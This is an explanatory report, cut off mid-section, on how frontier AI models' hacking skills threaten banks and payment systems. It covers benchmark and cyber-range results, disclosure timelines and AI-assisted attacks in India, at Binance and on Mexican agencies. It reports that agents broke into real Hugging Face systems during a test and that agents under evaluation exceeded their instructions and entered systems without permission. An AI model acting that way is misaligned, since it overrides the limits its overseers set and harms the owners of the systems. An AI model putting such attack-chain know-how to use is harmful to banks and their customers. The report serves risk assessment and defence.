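# Frontier AI and the security of the financial system: the risk of attack and the race to fix flaws first

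## What is at stake when a flaw is found in software that banks use?

Banks, payment systems and stock exchanges run on software, and all large software contains flaws. Some flaws let an outsider read private data, move money or shut a system down. Finding them used to require scarce and expensive specialists. Frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, can now do much of this work. They read code, spot a flaw and in many cases write the program that exploits it. Criminals and hostile states can use this ability to break in, while banks and their software suppliers can use it to find and repair the flaws first.

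On 7 April 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Jerome Powell, then chair of the Federal Reserve, raised the matter with the chief executives of the largest banks at a meeting at the Treasury in Washington. The same day, Anthropic, an AI company, announced a new model, Claude Mythos Preview. Because of the model's skill at hacking, the company gave it only to selected organisations, under a programme called Project Glasswing.

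Much of what the public knows about the meeting comes from unnamed sources. *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic’s New AI* (Bloomberg, 2026) relies on them for its guest list: Jane Fraser of Citigroup, Ted Pick of Morgan Stanley, Brian Moynihan of Bank of America, Charlie Scharf of Wells Fargo and David Solomon of Goldman Sachs. Jamie Dimon of JPMorgan Chase could not attend. The sources said Bessent and Powell wanted to make sure the banks knew of the risks from Mythos and similar models and were taking precautions. Some of the sources saw Powell's presence as a sign that the officials were worried about systemic risk, the risk that trouble at some firms disrupts the whole financial system.

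The statements on the record are calmer. Kevin Hassett, the White House economic adviser, confirmed the meeting on television, saying that the bankers were already in town and that the two officials "went through the cyber risks" with them, according to a Reuters report in Claims Journal, *Bessent, Powell Warned Bank CEOs About Anthropic Model Risks, Sources Say* (2026). Solomon, who attended, said the chief executives had come for a regular meeting of their trade group, which had discussed cyber risk with the Treasury before, Banking Dive reported. In Semafor's *Bessent* (2026), Bessent complained that the story "got overdramatized", but said in the same interview that both the probability and the severity of cyber risk had got worse. A Treasury spokesman said the department planned further meetings with regulators and institutions, according to CBS News's *Fed Chair Jerome Powell, Treasury's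 Bessent and top bank CEOs met*. Dimon, who had missed the meeting, told investors on a call a week later that JPMorgan was very well protected but that AI had "made it harder", CIO Dive reported.

So the reports that the meeting was urgent come mainly from unnamed sources, though the reports of its subject do not. The subject is slightly odd for bankers because, as Bloomberg noted, none of the flaws that Anthropic described on 7 April concerned financial institutions specifically. They were in operating systems, web browsers and other general-purpose programs.

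### The software behind a payment

Suppose a company pays a supplier $5 million through its bank's website. The company's browser and the bank's server set up an encrypted connection, usually with a cryptography library that somebody else wrote. A web server program receives the instruction and passes it to the bank's own payment application. That application checks the balance in a database, screens the payment for fraud and sanctions violations (often with a commercial product) and sends a message to Fedwire, the Federal Reserve's system for large payments. Fedwire moves the money from the paying bank's account at the Fed to the receiving bank's. All of these machines need an operating system, and some may be in a cloud company's data centre.

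A share trade passes through more organisations. The broker's system sends an order to an exchange, where matching software pairs it with a seller's. A clearing house then steps between the two sides and works out what each of its members owes. Settlement, the exchange of shares for money, normally follows one business day later in the United States, on the books of a securities depository and of the banks that hold the cash. Each organisation runs in-house code and commercial packages, and depends on the services of outside firms, known as third-party providers. If the system that moves the cash stops, the shares cannot settle either, even if the depository's own software is sound.

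Much of the code that banks' systems are built on is open source, which means that anyone may read and reuse it, and volunteers often maintain it. *A Mythos moment?* (Aldasoro, Auer and colleagues, 2026), a bulletin of the Bank for International Settlements, counts banks and payment systems among the most heavily targeted and most densely interconnected parts of the economy, and stresses their reliance on long chains of commercial software, open-source software and suppliers. Anthropic's public record of findings lists flaws in the Linux operating system, the nginx web server, the PostgreSQL database and the OpenSSL encryption library. Although none of these is banking software, it would be hard to find a large bank that doesn't use at least one of them.

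A flaw in shared code can expose thousands of firms at once, though a single repair can also protect them. Aldasoro and colleagues add that a firm that pays to find such a flaw gets only part of the benefit, so firms may search less than would be good for the system.

Fedwire carried more than 54 million transfers worth over $283 trillion in the first quarter of 2026, according to *Threats to US payment rails helped trigger Bessent’s AI worries* (Mueller, 2026). Private alternatives lack the capacity to take over all of that traffic. Mueller's unnamed sources say that financial institutions warned Bessent earlier in the year that advanced models could leave the Fed's payment systems vulnerable, but Mueller does not describe any actual flaw in Fedwire.

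### From discovery to installation

A vulnerability is a flaw in software, or in how it is set up, that someone can use to break security. An exploit is code or a method that turns a vulnerability into actual access or damage. A typical case involves wolfSSL, an open-source cryptography library in billions of devices. Among other things, wolfSSL checks certificates, the digital documents that websites use to prove they belong to, say, a particular bank. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that Mythos Preview found a vulnerability in wolfSSL and built an exploit for it. An attacker could have used the exploit to forge certificates and put up a fake bank website that looked genuine to customers.

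A flaw is called a zero-day until the makers of the program learn of it and can fix it, because they have had zero days to prepare. Whoever finds the flaw needs to tell them, but someone must first confirm that it is real. In Anthropic's usual process, its own staff or one of six outside security firms reproduce the problem, judge its severity, look for an existing fix and write a report. These checks are necessary because open-source maintainers already receive a great many worthless AI-written bug reports.

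The maintainers then write a patch, a change to the software that removes the vulnerability. As of May 2026, Anthropic put the average time to patch a serious flaw found by Mythos Preview at two weeks. That average can only include flaws already patched, and most had not been. By 2 November, the company had reported 5,087 flaws of all severities to 680 open-source projects and knew of patches for 629 of the flaws. The true number is probably somewhat higher, since maintainers sometimes fix a flaw without announcing it.

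A published patch protects a bank only after the bank installs it, as Tim Willis of Project Zero, a Google team that looks for flaws in widely used software, pointed out in iTnews' *Google's Project Zero to make faster vulnerability announcements*. Patches for a library such as wolfSSL take longer to reach banks, because after its maintainers repair the library, the makers of products that contain it must build the repaired version into their own updates before a bank can install anything. A firm's exposure window is the time during which an exploit exists and the firm has not installed the patch. This window is often longer than banks would like, because they have to test changes to systems that must keep running.

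### When to tell the public

Whoever finds a flaw has to decide when to publish it. Publishing immediately would reveal the flaw to attackers before a fix exists, but never publishing would let a slow software maker leave its customers unknowingly exposed for years. Coordinated disclosure is a compromise in which the finder tells the maker privately and publishes the flaw after a deadline.

By convention, the deadline for disclosing a flaw publicly is 90 days, or about 45 days after the patch if that comes sooner, so that users have time to install it. Google Project Zero (2019) attaches a notice to each report with the same 90-day deadline but allows only 30 days after a fix. If attackers are already using the flaw, it cuts the 90 days to seven. In July 2025, Willis (2025) announced a trial in which the team also publishes, within about a week of each report, which product has a flaw and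 when the deadline expires, but not the technical details. The aim is to let companies further down the supply chain prepare for a patch they will need.

A patch gives attackers a clue to the flaw it fixes, because anyone can compare the old and new versions of a program and see what changed. Skilled people used to need weeks to turn such clues into an exploit. Mythos Preview can do it in hours, according to Anthropic research described in Axios' *Anthropic's Mythos can exploit new flaws in hours* (2026). If so, withholding the written details of a flaw for another 30 or 45 days after the patch protects users less than it did, at least against attackers who have a comparable model.

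Anthropic has since shortened its deadlines. For flaws reported from 1 January 2027, *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* gives makers 30 days for the two most severe classes of flaw and 45 days for the rest, with a target of seven days where attackers are already exploiting a flaw. The 90-day deadline still covers flaws reported before then. Anthropic will still generally wait 30 days after a patch before it publishes full technical details. Some maintainers had already asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly because they could not keep up, and if a deadline expires before the patch is ready, every user is left with a publicly known flaw and no fix. Makers who are making progress can get a 14-day extension, but that helps only a little if their backlog is months long.

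A bank usually neither discovers the flaw nor makes the software that contains it. It typically learns of the flaw when the patch or public notice appears, and its own work starts then. Outsiders are unlikely to report flaws in code that a bank wrote for itself, so the bank must find and fix those flaws and install the fixes alone.

Public notices of flaws usually carry a CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) number, so that a supplier, a regulator and a bank can be sure they are discussing the same flaw. The one in wolfSSL is CVE-2026-5194. The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) rates the severity of each flaw with a score of up to 10. A flaw scores higher if an attacker needs less effort and prior access to exploit it, and if a successful attack would do more harm. Scores of nine and above count as critical. Aldasoro and colleagues calculate that the number of new critical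 CVEs rose from about seven a day in 2018–21 to 10 a day in 2022–25, and to almost 20 a day between 1 April and 18 May 2026. They warn against attributing the whole increase to AI, because the software industry and the number of people searching for flaws have also grown.

A bank cannot decide which flaws to fix first by severity score alone, because the score rates a flaw in general, while the danger to a particular bank depends on where it runs the software. A critical flaw on an isolated test machine may matter less than a moderate one on a server that can be reached from the internet.

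### One skill, two uses

A programmer repairing a flaw and an attacker exploiting it both have to work out what makes the program misbehave and why. Someone who can read code well enough to repair a flaw therefore has most of the skill needed to exploit it. This is the simplest argument that AI's skill with code is dual use, meaning that it serves both attack and defence.

Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) write in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* that Anthropic did not explicitly train Mythos Preview to hack. They attribute the ability to general progress in coding, reasoning and working without supervision, which also made the model better at patching. If that is right, a developer cannot easily build a model that is excellent at repairing software and useless for attacking it. In the team's tests, when the model found a flaw, it returned a bug report with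 a demonstration exploit. Maintainers want such an exploit as proof that the flaw is real, but a criminal would want it to attack the software.

Epoch AI, a research group, cautions that finding flaws and developing exploits should not be treated as one capability. Carlini and colleagues report, for example, that Mythos Preview found a flaw in software that cloud companies use to keep their customers' programs separate, but could not produce a working exploit for it. Anthropic had also judged an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, far better at finding and fixing flaws than at exploiting them. The gap between the two skills varies from flaw to flaw and has narrowed from one model to the next.

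A working exploit does not move any money by itself. The attacker has to reach a machine that runs the flawed version, get from there to the systems that matter, gain the permissions of someone authorised to release payments, and stay unnoticed throughout. Security specialists call this sequence an attack chain. The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell, in a memo to clients after the April meeting, *Treasury Secretary and Federal Reserve Chair Warn Bank CEOs About Cybersecurity Risks* (2026), recommends defending against the later steps by dividing networks into separate parts, restricting who can use what, and detecting intruders quickly. These measures can work even against a zero-day because defenders do not need to know which flaw the attacker used. AI may also help the attacker with these steps. Aldasoro and colleagues point out that each step produces logs and error messages that a model can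 use to check whether the step worked, although defenders can apply the same reasoning to spot an intrusion.

According to Sullivan & Cromwell, a company can install a patch reliably only if it has a complete and current inventory of its devices and applications, enough trained people to test and deploy the change, and records that show which machines still lack it. Even if an AI model writes an excellent patch, a bank still needs all three. The bank also has to protect all its systems all the time, because an attacker needs only one way in. If a bank patches 4,950 of its 5,000 servers, 50 are still vulnerable, and the risk depends largely on what an intruder can reach from them.

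## How capable are frontier models at hacking in tests?

On 1 December 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, published results from Zero Energy, the hardest cyber range it has built. A cyber range is a simulated computer network in which a model attempts a multi-step attack. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that the two OpenAI models compromised the network without human help in every run they completed. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs. EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) adds that GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11 before an unrelated infrastructure fault stopped the twelfth. An older OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed every time.

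The improvement was quick. OpenAI gave Sol to a small group of partners on 26 June, according to *When machines attack*, a paper for bank supervisors by Crisanto, Currat and Yong (2026). OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra ten weeks later, on 4 September.

AISI designed Zero Energy in consultation with the National Cyber Security Centre, the UK's cyber security agency. The network has stronger security controls than AISI's earlier ranges, and its designers did not plant a route to takeover, so the models had to find their own. The fastest GPT-6.2 Astra run took 5 hours 18 minutes and used about $50 of computing, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). Thesis9 also notes that no security team was watching the network and that a setup error gave the model a head start. AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, and it warns that the results do not describe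 the versions on public sale.

AISI's results on Zero Energy cover only OpenAI models, so they can't be used to compare those models with Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 or Google's Gemini 4. AISI expects to test other companies' models too. CyScenarioBench, a test by the security company Irregular, allows a rougher comparison with earlier Anthropic models. It requires a model to plan an attack, carry it out from start to finish and recover from its own mistakes. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra succeeded 59% of the time and Sol 27%. Epoch AI lists scores of 29% for Mythos Preview and 37% for its June successor, Claude Mythos 5, and checked with Irregular that different companies' scores are comparable.

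Irregular also had the two OpenAI models attack real software and hardware. GPT-6 Astra solved 63% of the challenges that Irregular rates easy, 30% of the medium ones and 39% of the hard ones, while Sol solved between 14% and 17% at each level. Both did better on hard challenges than on medium ones, so the ratings only loosely predict how often a model will succeed. Neither solved any of the seven challenges in the top "Elite" class, and Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, according to Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*. In an announcement quoted by Alex Goryachev, OpenAI nevertheless judged that GPT-6 Astra "meets the Critical threshold in cybersecurity" under its own safety policy.

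Many of the figures that central banks and supervisors quote are older. They come from tests of Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in spring 2026, and they measure different things.

### Single skills: capture-the-flag tasks

In a capture-the-flag task, testers plant a flaw in a small system and hide a piece of text, the "flag", behind it. The model passes if it finds the flaw, exploits it and returns the flag. Each task tests one or two skills, such as working out what a program does without seeing its source code, or spotting a weakness in how a system encrypts data. AISI has 95 of these tasks at four levels of difficulty.

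Testers also have to decide how long a model may keep trying. They set this limit in tokens, the small chunks of text a model reads and writes. For the harder tasks, AISI allows up to 50 million tokens per attempt and averages five attempts.

Before April 2025, no model could complete any of the expert-level tasks. A year later, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported that Mythos Preview succeeded on 73% of them. Aldasoro and colleagues cite a second AISI post, published about two weeks later on 30 April, which gives 68.6% for the same model and 71.4% for GPT-5.5. Both Mythos Preview figures use the same limit of 50 million tokens, so the token budget does not explain the gap. Mythos Preview is ahead of GPT-5.5 on the first figure but behind it on the second, so it is safest to treat the models as level on this test.

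Solving two-thirds of expert puzzles is impressive, but it doesn't show that a model can complete a full attack chain, which can take human experts many hours or even days.

### Whole networks: cyber ranges

AISI built its first two ranges to test that kind of sustained work. "The Last Ones" is a simulated company network that takes 32 steps to attack, from looking around to full control. The model starts with access to the network and must collect passwords and move through several systems to reach a protected internal database. AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours, while Crisanto and colleagues give 14 to 20.

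"Cooling Tower" has only seven steps, but each takes much more work. The attacker begins in an ordinary office network, crosses into the equipment that runs a simulated power plant and interferes with its cooling. A human expert would need about 15 hours. On both ranges, AISI allows a model up to 100 million tokens per attempt.

| Range | Model | Attempts that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Mythos Preview, first version tested | 3 of 10 |
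| The Last Ones | Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | Mythos Preview, first version tested | none |
| Cooling Tower | Mythos Preview, newer version | 3 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | GPT-5.5 | none |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | none |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

Published counts for Mythos Preview differ because AISI tested two versions. Its April post covers the earlier version, which was the first model to finish The Last Ones. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports higher counts for a newer, stronger version that AISI received later. According to Epoch AI, Anthropic gave the newer version to the organisations in Project Glasswing, so the higher counts are a better guide to what those organisations could use. Crisanto and colleagues attribute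 the GPT-5.5 result to GPT-5.5-Cyber, a variant for vetted security specialists, but AISI's own post lists the model as GPT-5.5.

Unfinished attempts also matter, because an attack that stalls halfway may already have yielded passwords that a human criminal could use to continue it. The first version of Mythos Preview completed 22 of the 32 steps on average, and Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model at the time, completed 16. On Cooling Tower, the first version of Mythos Preview failed because it got stuck in the office part of the network. It never reached the industrial equipment, so its score is little evidence of how it would have handled that equipment.

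### From a known flaw to a working exploit: ExploitGym

When Anthropic launched Mythos Preview, it found no public test of exploit-writing hard enough to measure the model. ExploitGym was one of the tests that filled this gap in May. Academic researchers designed it, and staff at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google helped by providing access to their models and running some of the experiments.

*ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) tests models on 898 flaws that people or automated tools had found in real software. There are 520 in ordinary programs, 185 in the part of the Chrome browser that runs the code in web pages, and 193 in the Linux kernel, the core of that operating system. For each flaw, the model receives the source code, a description of the problem and an input that triggers it, but not the patch. The model has two hours to write an exploit that uses the flaw to run unauthorized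 code, and it must fetch a hidden flag to prove that the exploit works. A second AI model checks that the exploit used the given flaw.

Mythos Preview produced working exploits for 157 of the flaws, GPT-5.5 for 120, its predecessor GPT-5.4 for 54 and Claude Opus 4.6 for 15. Mythos Preview's 157 is 17% of the total, but many of the flaws cannot be exploited by anyone. The test's designers told Epoch AI that perhaps 60–70% can be. If the figure is 65%, Mythos Preview exploited about 27% of the exploitable flaws and GPT-5.5 about 21%.

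In another 69 cases for Mythos Preview and 90 for GPT-5.5, the model got the flag through a different flaw from the one it had been given. Usually it had found a more useful flaw nearby. Occasionally it abandoned the given flaw as unworkable and searched for another. Wang and colleagues leave these cases out of the main score, even though they would count as successes for an attacker.

Those results come from programs with their standard defences switched off. These defences are decades old and include placing a program's data at unpredictable addresses in memory, so that an attacker cannot tell in advance where to aim an exploit. When the team repeated the successful attempts with the defences on, most failed, with Mythos Preview's total falling from 157 to 45 and GPT-5.5's from 120 to 21.

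By September, that reassurance looked weaker. Goryachev reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of 41 browser flaws with standard defences on, up from the previous model's 78.5%. ExploitBench is easier in one respect, because its designers chose flaws they knew or strongly suspected to be exploitable. To get the top score, a model also only has to run code inside the browser's sandbox, a sealed-off area that a real attacker would still have to escape.

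Models can score low on ExploitGym for reasons other than a lack of skill. Claude Opus 4.7 exploited only seven flaws, fewer than the older Opus 4.6, largely because it often concluded early that a flaw could not be exploited and gave up. GPT-5.4 refused 36 tasks on safety grounds. When the team raised the time limit from two hours to six, Opus 4.6 made little progress after the first 30 minutes, while Mythos Preview was still adding exploits well after the second hour. Across all runs, the models together exploited 239 of the flaws.

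ExploitGym starts from a flaw that somebody has already found, so it doesn't test whether models can find flaws themselves. Epoch AI pointed out in June that no public test of finding flaws in source code was still hard enough to separate the best models, so the evidence on that skill comes mostly from what companies have found in practice.

### How fast the models are improving

AISI uses its capture-the-flag tasks to estimate the speed of progress. It assigns each task a length, which is the time a human expert would need. AISI timed experts on over a third of the tasks and relies on experts' guesses for the rest. It runs each model on all the tasks with a limit of 2.5 million tokens. It then estimates the model's time horizon from the results, which is the task length at which the model would succeed 80% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in 2025, had a time horizon of 16 minutes.

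Finally, AISI fits an exponential curve through the horizons of the best models at each date:

horizon after *t* months = starting horizon × 2^(*t*/*d*)

Here *d* is the doubling time in months, which AISI estimated at 8 in November 2025. By February 2026, it had cut the estimate to 4.7, based on models since late 2024. That change raises the implied growth over a year from just under threefold to nearly sixfold.

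The horizon measures how hard a task is for people, not how quickly the model works. Crisanto and colleagues take the trend as a sign that defenders will have less time to patch. They may well be right, but that conclusion needs separate evidence on how long models take to build exploits.

The estimate of 4.7 months holds up reasonably well. Leaving out any single model keeps it between 4.1 and 5.0 months. Data from METR, a research non-profit that applies a similar method to general software work, imply 4.2 months. According to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*, Lyptus Research tested ten security professionals and estimated 5.7 months for hacking tasks since 2024, although it used a 50% success rate.

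However, AISI's method works less well for the newest models because it has too few long tasks. Only six would take an expert eight hours or more, and the longest would take 12. Even with the tight token limit, Mythos Preview solved all six every time, and GPT-5.5 solved five of them every time. Both models scored well above the trend, but AISI can't measure exactly how far above. Without the limit, AISI can't calculate a horizon for either model. The same tasks are unlikely to reveal much about GPT-6 Astra.

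Epoch AI tried to get round the problem by combining about 15 cyber security tests into one index. On that index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was two or three months ahead.

### What an attack costs

Aldasoro and colleagues estimate that a full attack chain uses about 100 million tokens, which is also the most that AISI allows per attempt on its ranges. At July 2026 prices, the chain would cost $5,000 to $10,000 on Mythos Preview. Other leading models of the time, such as GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, would cost about a fifth as much, and cheap models such as DeepSeek as little as $50 to $100.

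These prices are per attempt, but an attacker cares about the price per success. If attempts are independent, the expected cost of one success is the cost of an attempt divided by the chance that it works. On The Last Ones, where the newer Mythos Preview succeeded six times in ten, that is roughly $8,000 to $17,000. A cheap model at $75 a try could match the middle of that range even if it succeeded only once in about 170 tries. But a low price doesn't help if the model never succeeds, and before Mythos Preview, AISI had not seen any model finish The Last Ones. On a real network, each failed attempt also gives the defenders another chance to notice the attack.

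Records from ExploitGym show that the price of an attempt can be a misleading guide to the cost of a working exploit. GLM-5.1, a Chinese model, cost an average of $6.39 per flaw attempted, and GPT-5.5 cost $34.55. But GLM-5.1 exploited only four flaws, so its total cost comes to about $1,400 per working exploit, compared with about $260 for GPT-5.5.

Cheap models may not stay weak for long. Booz Allen, a US consultancy and government contractor, tested 18 models on breaking into a live network, and only Claude Mythos completed the task (Constantin, 2026, *Booz Allen ranked 18 AI models on hacking*). An inexpensive harness, the software that organises a model's work and connects it to tools, then closed the gap. In July, AISI found that open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, were only four to seven months behind the frontier on its cyber tests.

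The best models are also getting cheaper to use. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run on Zero Energy succeeded at a cost of $50, about a hundredth of the low estimate for Mythos Preview on an easier network. The other runs presumably cost more, and the two figures come from different methods, but Aldasoro and colleagues' price for a capable attacker already looks too high.

### How the tests differ from a real bank

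AISI acknowledges that its first two ranges are easier to attack than real company networks. The model starts inside the network, and the designers planted the weaknesses. No defenders are watching, and the model is not penalised for actions that would set off an alarm in a real company. Crisanto and colleagues point out that the networks also contain fewer machines, users and files than a real company's. In April, AISI concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack "small, weakly defended and vulnerable" company systems once it had access.

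Some of these objections don't apply to Zero Energy, which has better controls and no planted route. But it still has no security team, while a large bank has people and software looking for intruders at all hours. An attacker with only minutes before someone disconnects a machine faces a different problem from one with five undisturbed hours.

None of these ranges is a copy of a bank, and nobody has published a test of whether a frontier model can get from a bank's office network to a completed theft. A model's success rate on Zero Energy therefore does not measure its chance of robbing a bank, although it may be able to rob one.

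Other features of the tests make the models look weaker than they are. AISI's token limits cut off attempts that were still making progress, and AISI expects that higher limits would raise scores on its ranges. ExploitGym gave each model one attempt per flaw and no specialist hacking tools, and it gave almost all the models the same general instructions. A patient attacker could improve on all of these conditions.

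Safeguards matter more than any of this for a criminal with an ordinary subscription. When Wang and colleagues switched OpenAI's standard filters back on, GPT-5.5 produced no exploits, and the filters blocked 88% of attempts before the model had acted. That result covers only the team's default instructions, and a determined attacker would try to disguise the request.

In July 2026, during an internal test with safeguards relaxed, OpenAI's agents broke into real systems at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Crisanto and colleagues consider this preliminary evidence that skills shown in tests carry over to the real world. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports that models from Google, Anthropic and Meta also reached real systems during security tests that summer.

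## Have attackers used AI against financial institutions?

Yes, and some have stolen money. The clearest cases come from India, where attackers using AI tools triggered unauthorised payments at banks and payment firms in autumn 2026. By early December, nobody had disclosed an AI-assisted attack that disrupted the financial system as a whole.

CERT-In, India's national agency for cyber incidents, first warned of the campaign on 9 October. Its November update listed non-bank lenders, payment firms and cryptocurrency exchanges among the targets, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Cert-In* (2026). Prokerala's *CERT-In warns financial firms as AI-driven 'Crafty Falcon' cyberattacks escalate* (2026) reports that the attackers used publicly available AI hacking tools that write attack scripts, adapt to a system's responses and carry out much of an attack with little human help. They often struck at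 weekends and on holidays, when fewer people were watching. Some firms reported break-ins after acting on the earlier warning, and in several cases attackers returned to firms that had not fully fixed their weaknesses.

The Hacker News' *AI-Assisted Cyberattacks Trigger Unauthorized Payments at Indian Banks and Fintech Firms* (2026) quotes a CERT-In statement that AI agents cut the time from first entry to final impact "from days to a few hours". The Indian Cybercrime Coordination Centre, a separate government body, says the intruders got in through unpatched software or badly configured servers. Hindustan Times' *Cert-In, I4C warn financial firms of AI-driven cyberattacks, unauthorised fund transfers* (2026) reports that the stolen money went to mule accounts, which criminals use to receive and pass on stolen funds, and quickly left them through India's ordinary transfer systems.

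The centre describes the unauthorised payments only as "multi-crore". A crore is 10 million rupees, roughly $100,000, so the total could range from a few hundred thousand dollars to many millions.

In mid-November, CERT-In described incidents in which attackers changed business records or approval arrangements instead of attacking the payment software directly. Each firm's normal process then paid out without raising an alarm. CERT-In has not said who was responsible or how much they took. A patch might have kept the attackers out, but once they were inside, the best protection was for someone to check the changed records independently.

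### The Binance theft

On 29 October 2026, thieves took about $6.3 billion in cryptocurrency from Binance, the world's largest crypto exchange. It may be the largest financial theft ever. The FBI and the US Secret Service blamed a North Korean hacking group called TraderTraitor (Greig, *FBI blames N. Korea’s TraderTraitor for Binance theft*, 2026). North Korea denies it. The FBI had already blamed the same group for stealing $1.4 billion from another exchange, Bybit, in 2025.

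Binance's own report traces the theft to June. An engineer on the team that develops its wallets, which hold and move its crypto, downloaded a programming tool that hackers had tampered with. Binance noticed, replaced the computer and changed the engineer's credentials. But by then the attackers had learned what the engineer worked on and with whom, according to Constantin (2026), in *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack*.

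In September, the attackers approached a second engineer, who was looking for a new job. Someone posing as a project director at a company that did not exist arranged several interviews, including a video call with the supposed chief executive. The engineer then downloaded a coding test that contained malware.

On 20 October, the attackers used this engineer's computer and one of Binance's internal AI tools to take control of two wallet developers' systems. Nine days later, they launched the theft from one developer's computer with credentials stolen from the other, according to a Reuters report in AsiaOne, *Binance hackers used fake job interview in $8b attack* (2026). In four minutes, they took 233 million units of the cryptocurrency XRP from five internet-connected wallets, then moved on to bitcoin and other currencies. Binance suspended withdrawals, but some transfers still went through,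 the last nearly four hours after the first.

By 3 November, Binance and others had frozen or intercepted about $2.85 billion, which left roughly $3.45 billion missing. Binance promised to cover its customers' losses, drew on its reserves and reopened within days. The theft did not cause a wider financial crisis.

The only AI with a documented part in the theft belonged to Binance. Ori Segal, who runs the security firm Cybore, said in The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* that the novelty was that the victim had AI, not that the attacker did. The attackers otherwise relied on tampered software, a fake recruiter, a malicious file, stolen credentials and an overly broad permission, all familiar methods that Segal said did not require an AI model.

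Segal shows that the attackers could have managed the other steps without AI, but they may still have used it. The press accounts also don't make clear what the internal tool did. If it could run commands or reach other machines, whoever controlled it could do the same. A bank that gives its staff tools with these abilities needs to limit the tools' access as it would an employee's.

Others see a larger role for AI. After the theft, Binance's founder, Changpeng Zhao, said that "AI is just making hacking so much easier now". 24/7 Wall St.'s *Binance's $6.3 Billion Hack* (2026) presents this as blaming AI for the breach, but Zhao was talking about hacking in general and gave no evidence about this case. Roberts (2026), in *Binance will survive the $6.3 billion hack*, finds no evidence that AI agents carried out the attack, but infers from the speed of the attack and the laundering that the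 hackers were at least using AI to improve their methods.

Speed is weak evidence of AI use, because ordinary programs are fast too. Elliptic, a firm that traces cryptocurrency, counted about 40,000 laundering transactions through some 12,000 wallets, with the money moving to a new wallet every 25 seconds. Greig reports that Elliptic's co-founder, Tom Robinson, still thought this was probably conventional automation under human supervision.

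### Why AI is hard to detect in an attack

Attackers do not report which tools they used. A victim's logs may show what commands ran and when, but a command looks the same whether a person or a model wrote it. Richard Teng, Binance's chief executive, said the hackers who attacked the exchange destroyed their tools and traces as they went. If attackers run an open-weight model on their own computers, no AI company has a record of it.

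This probably leads to errors in both directions. Investigators may record an attack as an ordinary break-in when an AI model carried out most of it. But a hacked company may find it less embarrassing to blame AI than its own controls, and security firms have a commercial incentive to overstate AI's role. Even when an attacker is known to have used AI, the attack might have succeeded without it.

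An AI agent inside a bank's systems may not be working for a criminal. In October 2026, some large US banks were finding unvetted third-party agents inside customers' accounts, according to Raw Story's *Mass ‘Black October’ panic as insiders suddenly whisper about possible internet lockdowns* (2026). *Breaking news* (Marcus, 2026) relays an Axios report of the same findings under a headline about banks "taking hits from AI agents". Neither account shows that the agents stole anything, and customers may have let some of them in to manage their money. In India, CERT-In has disclosed that AI agents under research and evaluation exceeded their instructions and entered systems without permission.

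The best evidence that attackers used AI comes from records of what they asked a model to do. AI companies hold such records, and attackers occasionally leave copies where others can find them.

### Anthropic's study of banned accounts

*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) examined 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026. It matched each account's activity to MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of attackers' methods, and recorded 13,873 actions covering 482 techniques.

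Most of this activity was preparation. About two-thirds of the accounts used Claude to develop malware. Only 54 used it for lateral movement, or moving from one machine to others inside a network.

The team also gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100, the sum of ratings for the threat the user posed, the model's contribution, and the harm the activity caused or could have caused. The share of accounts rated medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of the period to 56% in the second. Users' technical skill was only weakly related to the rest of the score, so the highest-risk accounts did not belong only to expert hackers.

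An espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025 received the maximum risk score of 100. It used 30 techniques, but dozens of medium-risk accounts each used about as many. It differed from those accounts in its harness, which let Claude run commands and choose the next step without waiting for a person.

The rise from 33% to 56% is hard to interpret. Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may have contributed. They also found that the most common techniques changed little during the year, and that the typical account used 16 techniques in both halves of the year. The share of accounts above a cut-off can jump even if most scores rise only slightly. A high score also doesn't mean that an attack succeeded, because the score includes potential harm.

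One company's bans are also a poor guide to how many attackers use AI. Anthropic could not include people it had failed to catch or who used only other companies' models, and it selected accounts it had enough detail about. It did not report how many of the accounts targeted banks. The study does show that hundreds of account holders used a commercial model for malicious hacking, and that a few dozen used it to move through networks. All of this happened before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview.

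### One hacker, nine government agencies

A breach in Mexico gives a better idea of how much more one person can do with AI. Between late December 2025 and mid-February 2026, a single hacker broke into nine government agencies using Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's GPT-4.1. Gambit Security, an Israeli start-up, found the hacker's conversations with Claude in publicly accessible data, according to Claims Journal's *Hacker Used Anthropic’s Claude to Steal Sensitive Mexican Data* (2026).

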